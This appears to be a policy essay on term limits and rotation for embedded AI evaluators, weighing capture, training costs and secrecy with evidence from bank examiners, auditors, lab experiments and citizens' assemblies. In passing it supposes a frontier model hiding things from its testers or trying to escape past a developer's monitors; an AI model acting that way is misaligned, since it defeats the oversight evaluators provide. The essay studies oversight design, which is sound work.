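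The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they know the standards for the controls those auditors may have to check. The pledge requires auditors to be independent, but a company that hires its own auditor has considerable influence over what independence means. As Anthropic describes it, the pledge does not require auditors to leave after a fixed time.

The companies will also have trouble finding auditors everyone trusts. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, the movement several of Anthropic's first trustees belonged to. A large consulting firm avoids that complaint but may want to sell other services to the company it audits.

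### How an embedded evaluator can be captured

Evaluators can be captured without being bribed. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

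METR as an organisation also depends on the companies. According to its website, they have given it access to models and let it use them for free. It can't do much of its work without their cooperation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually candid in acknowledging that the need for good relations with companies affected its process and some of its judgement calls. A new evaluator would face this pressure as much as earlier ones did, so rotation would not reduce it.

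Rotation should limit the influence of friendship and habit, which build up over time, but it helps less with pressures that are present from the first day. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its examiners had missed so much. His 2009 report described a culture of deference towards the banks. One interviewee had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job, which is shorter than any practical term limit.

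### The cost of replacing people

Suppose a newcomer needs a year to learn a developer's systems well enough to be useful. If evaluators leave after three years and their departures are staggered, a third of them will be in training at any time, or two in a team of six. With a six-year limit, the share falls to a sixth, or one in a team of six.

An evaluator who stays longer does more years of useful work after her year of training, but also has more time to lose her independence. Suppose she is no use in her first year, is fully useful in her second, and then becomes less useful each year because she grows more reluctant to criticise people she knows. The table shows the average usefulness of a post if she loses 5, 10 or 20 percentage points a year.

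| Maximum stay | Share of posts in training | Average, losing 5 points a year | Average, losing 10 points | Average, losing 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 33% | 65% | 63% | 60% |
| 5 years | 20% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| 6 years | 17% | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| 10 years | 10% | 72% | 54% | 30% |

The rates of loss are invented, and nobody has measured them for AI evaluators. But the table shows that the best limit depends heavily on how quickly capture sets in. Letting people stay for ten years does little harm if capture is slow, but if it is fast, a three-year limit is better than a longer one, even with a third of the team in training. A limit of about five years does tolerably well in all three cases.

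### An experiment on bribery

The best experimental evidence that rotation reduces corruption comes from Klaus Abbink's *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004). The German government had told its departments to rotate staff in posts vulnerable to corruption, and Abbink tested the idea in a laboratory. One participant played a firm and could offer money to another, who played an official. The official then decided whether to favour the firm, which would cost the official a little and harm the other participants.

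The firm couldn't force a bribed official to do what it wanted, so bribery depended on trust. In an earlier experiment, the same firm and official had stayed together for 30 rounds and could learn to rely on each other. When Abbink instead paired firms and officials at random in every round, bribes fell by almost half, and harmful decisions resulting from bribery fell by about two-thirds.

The effect is large, and the design makes it fairly clear that breaking up the pairs caused it. But Abbink's officials changed partners after every decision, while an evaluator with a three-year limit would have hundreds of conversations with the same managers before leaving. His participants were also anonymous, whereas a company could tell a new evaluator that it had treated the last one generously, perhaps by hiring her, and so rebuild some of the trust that rotation was supposed to break.

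### Bank examiners

In banking, the precedent Amodei chose, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency generally moves the examiner in charge of a large US national bank after five years. Under a 2004 law, a senior examiner must wait a year before taking a paid position at a bank if she had continuing responsibility for it during at least two of her last twelve months in government.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studies what happens when a bank's examiner changes. Federal and state agencies take turns examining many American banks on a timetable set in advance. Neither the banks nor the examiners choose when to switch, so researchers can compare how the two agencies rate the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly reversed this by raising ratings more often, and more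 banks failed where state examiners were especially lenient relative to federal ones.

The study shows that an outsider's second look can reveal leniency that nobody could otherwise have measured. Because this rotation changed the agency as well as the person, the study doesn't show that replacing one examiner with a colleague would have had the same effect. AI companies could copy the rotation between agencies by having METR and another evaluator take turns answering the same question about the same developer. If one of them consistently found fewer problems, the public would have a reason to ask why.

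Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. But in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also generous to other firms that might have hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting.

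A term limit forces an evaluator to find another job. If she could stay for 20 years, she might think about her next job once or twice, but with a three-year limit she would be looking for work every third year. Without a cooling-off period, rotation could make her more interested in joining the company, even as it weakens her friendships with its staff.

### Auditors

Accountants have argued for decades about whether companies should rotate just the partner who leads their audit or the whole audit firm. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step aside after five years. The European Union also requires most listed companies to change their audit firm, normally after ten years, though member states can allow longer.

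In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied the rotation of audit partners in China, where they could see how often auditors had made a company correct its figures before publication. They found more corrections in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The new partner presumably noticed things her predecessor had come to accept. The departing partner may have worked harder because she knew someone would soon review her files.

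Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz found much less benefit in the United States in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (2021), which used data from the American audit regulator on a large number of listed companies. Audit quality did not decline on average over a partner's five years, and there was little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it. The five-year limit may already prevent a decline, but the data cannot show whether it does, because no partner could stay longer.

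Changing the whole firm seems more disruptive. Italy required it every nine years, and *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Mara Cameran, Jere Francis and colleagues, 2015) examined the results. New firms spent about 17% more hours than normal on their first audit but charged about 16% less to win the client, and they recovered the discount through higher fees later. The audited accounts were of lower quality in a new firm's first three years than in later ones.

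For AI evaluators, this suggests rotating people more often than organisations. METR could replace two of its six evaluators at Anthropic each year and keep its records, its methods and four people who know the company. If Anthropic replaced METR, all of these would be lost at once. But only changing the organisation addresses METR's dependence on good relations with Anthropic, so there is a case for doing that occasionally too, with the old and new evaluators overlapping for several months.

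The Chinese result also suggests that a handover is most useful when the newcomer has something definite to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. If the departing evaluator had accepted the company's claim that its monitors would catch a model trying to escape, her successor could recheck the evidence. Impressions of the company's general attitude to safety would be much harder to hand over.

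### What governors lose under term limits

Term limits for elected officials have a further drawback, because they remove the prospect of re-election as well as the person's experience. James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose (2011) separated these effects in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, using the fact that some American states limited governors to one term and others to two.

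First-term governors have equal experience of the office whether or not they may run again, so a difference in performance between those who may and those who may not should come from the prospect of facing voters. A difference between a first-term and a second-term governor who are both barred from running again should come from competence, since neither faces reelection. The second-term governor may have gained that competence on the job or may already have had it when voters chose to keep her.

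Both differences favoured longer service. The economy grew faster, and taxes, spending and the state's borrowing costs were lower, under governors who could run again than under those who couldn't, and under re-elected governors than under newcomers. Timothy Besley and Anne Case (1995) had found that taxes and spending rose under governors who could not run again, but the effect faded in later data. The study attributed this to many states having replaced one-term limits with two-term limits. Governors in their last term were therefore more experienced, which hid the effect of losing accountability.

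Embedded evaluators don't face voters, so a rotation rule wouldn't reduce their accountability to them. An evaluator who leaves Anthropic after five years still works for METR, which can promote, reassign or dismiss her. She has more reason to do well in her last year than a term-limited governor does, provided METR wants her to be tough. A government panel member who returns to private life has no such employer, and in that respect is closer to the governor.

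### East Belgium's changing council

Citizens' assemblies usually avoid the problem of long service because they disband after a few weekends, but they then lose everything their members have learned. The German-speaking part of Belgium, which has about 80,000 people, keeps some of this knowledge through a permanent Citizens' Council, which its parliament set up in 2019. The council has 24 members, who serve for 18 months. A third of them leave every six months, so 16 members always have at least six months' experience.

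The council chooses a subject and convenes a separate assembly of 25 to 50 people, newly drawn by lot, to make the policy recommendations. Parliament has to discuss these and give reasons if it rejects them, and the council follows what happens afterwards. New council members are drawn by lot from people who have already served in an assembly, so they know how the process works and waste less of their 18-month term than complete beginners would.

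An AI oversight body could divide its work the same way. A rotating council might track whether a company had kept its promises, while a new assembly considered each question about acceptable risk. The rotation rule would also have to cover the council's technical staff, who might otherwise outlast its members and come to run it.

A body with rotating membership can also represent groups that are too small to have a seat every time. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalaycı and Micha, 2026) gives the example of a population in which one group makes up half, another a quarter and two others an eighth each. A panel of four should give two seats to the largest group and one to the next. That leaves one seat for the two small groups, which can each hold it once if the organisers draw two successive panels.

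The algorithms that balance a single citizens' assembly don't plan ahead like this. Kalaycı and Micha want every group above a certain size to get a seat on each panel, and smaller groups to get one as seats add up over successive panels. If each panel has 24 seats, a group needs about 4.2% of the population to be sure of a seat on every panel, but about 2.1% is enough to be sure of one seat across two panels. They also want everyone to have the same overall chance of being drawn.

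These conditions are hard to satisfy all at once. The method measures how well one person can represent another by how similar they are, for instance in age, region and occupation. If each panel must be representative, and so must all the panels so far, taken together, the guaranteed closeness of the match gets about four times worse with each additional panel. After five panels the guarantee is about 1,000 times weaker, which makes it almost meaningless, though real panels could turn out much better than this worst case. If only the combined panels have to be representative, the guarantee doesn't weaken however many panels there are, but any single panel might be unbalanced.

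Membership that is balanced only over time is acceptable for a council that discusses a new subject every few months, but it would be dangerous for a team of evaluators. If a team had a specialist in biological weapons only every other year, the developer could train and release a model in a year when the team had none.

### Rotation where qualified people are scarce

Rotation worked in Athens because thousands of men could do the jobs, but very few people can tell whether a frontier model is hiding something from its testers. If each of the six companies that agreed to hire auditors had a team of six, there would be 36 posts. A three-year limit would require 12 new evaluators every year, and a six-year limit would require six. These are small numbers for a profession like accountancy, but METR and Apollo Research already supply people to the same few developers.

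Many of the qualified people have also worked for both AI developers and the bodies that oversee or evaluate them. Before Paul Christiano moved from Anthropic's trust to the OpenAI Foundation's board, he had led a research team at OpenAI, founded the organisation from which METR grew and run AI safety work at an American government institute. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also used to work at OpenAI. Barring everyone with such a history would exclude much of the available expertise. Requiring a year's wait between jobs would exclude far fewer people, but someone would have to pay them during that year, since some evaluators at nonprofits can't afford to go without a salary.

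Moving evaluators from one developer to another would keep them in the field. If half of a newcomer's year of training is about frontier models in general and half is about one company, an evaluator who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI needs only six more months of training. With three-year stays, a sixth of evaluators would be in training at any time, instead of a third. If OpenAI made excuses for a weak safeguard, she would also know whether Anthropic had built a stronger one despite the same difficulties.

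The obstacle to rotation is secrecy. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to remove information that could accelerate other developers, and it would hardly want an evaluator who had read the full version to work inside OpenAI next. METR already works with both companies and has to keep their secrets separate, but this would be harder for one person who knew both. A gap of six months or a year between placements would help, because technical secrets in AI lose their value quickly. The evaluator could spend that time on METR's public research.

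For now, limiting evaluators to about five years at any one developer seems more sensible than a shorter limit. Their departures would be staggered, and they would have a paid wait before joining the developer's staff. This is still uncertain, because the first teams arrived only in October 2026 and nobody knows how long evaluators take to learn the work or to lose their independence. METR could begin to find out by having a newcomer repeat some of a longer-serving colleague's assessments without seeing the colleague's results.

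The rule should also protect evaluators from being withdrawn too early. A company that disliked an evaluator could ask her employer to send somebody easier to work with, and an employer that needed access to the company might agree and call it rotation. If the agreement set each evaluator's departure date at the start, and let her employer withdraw her sooner only for a published reason, the company would have less to gain from asking.
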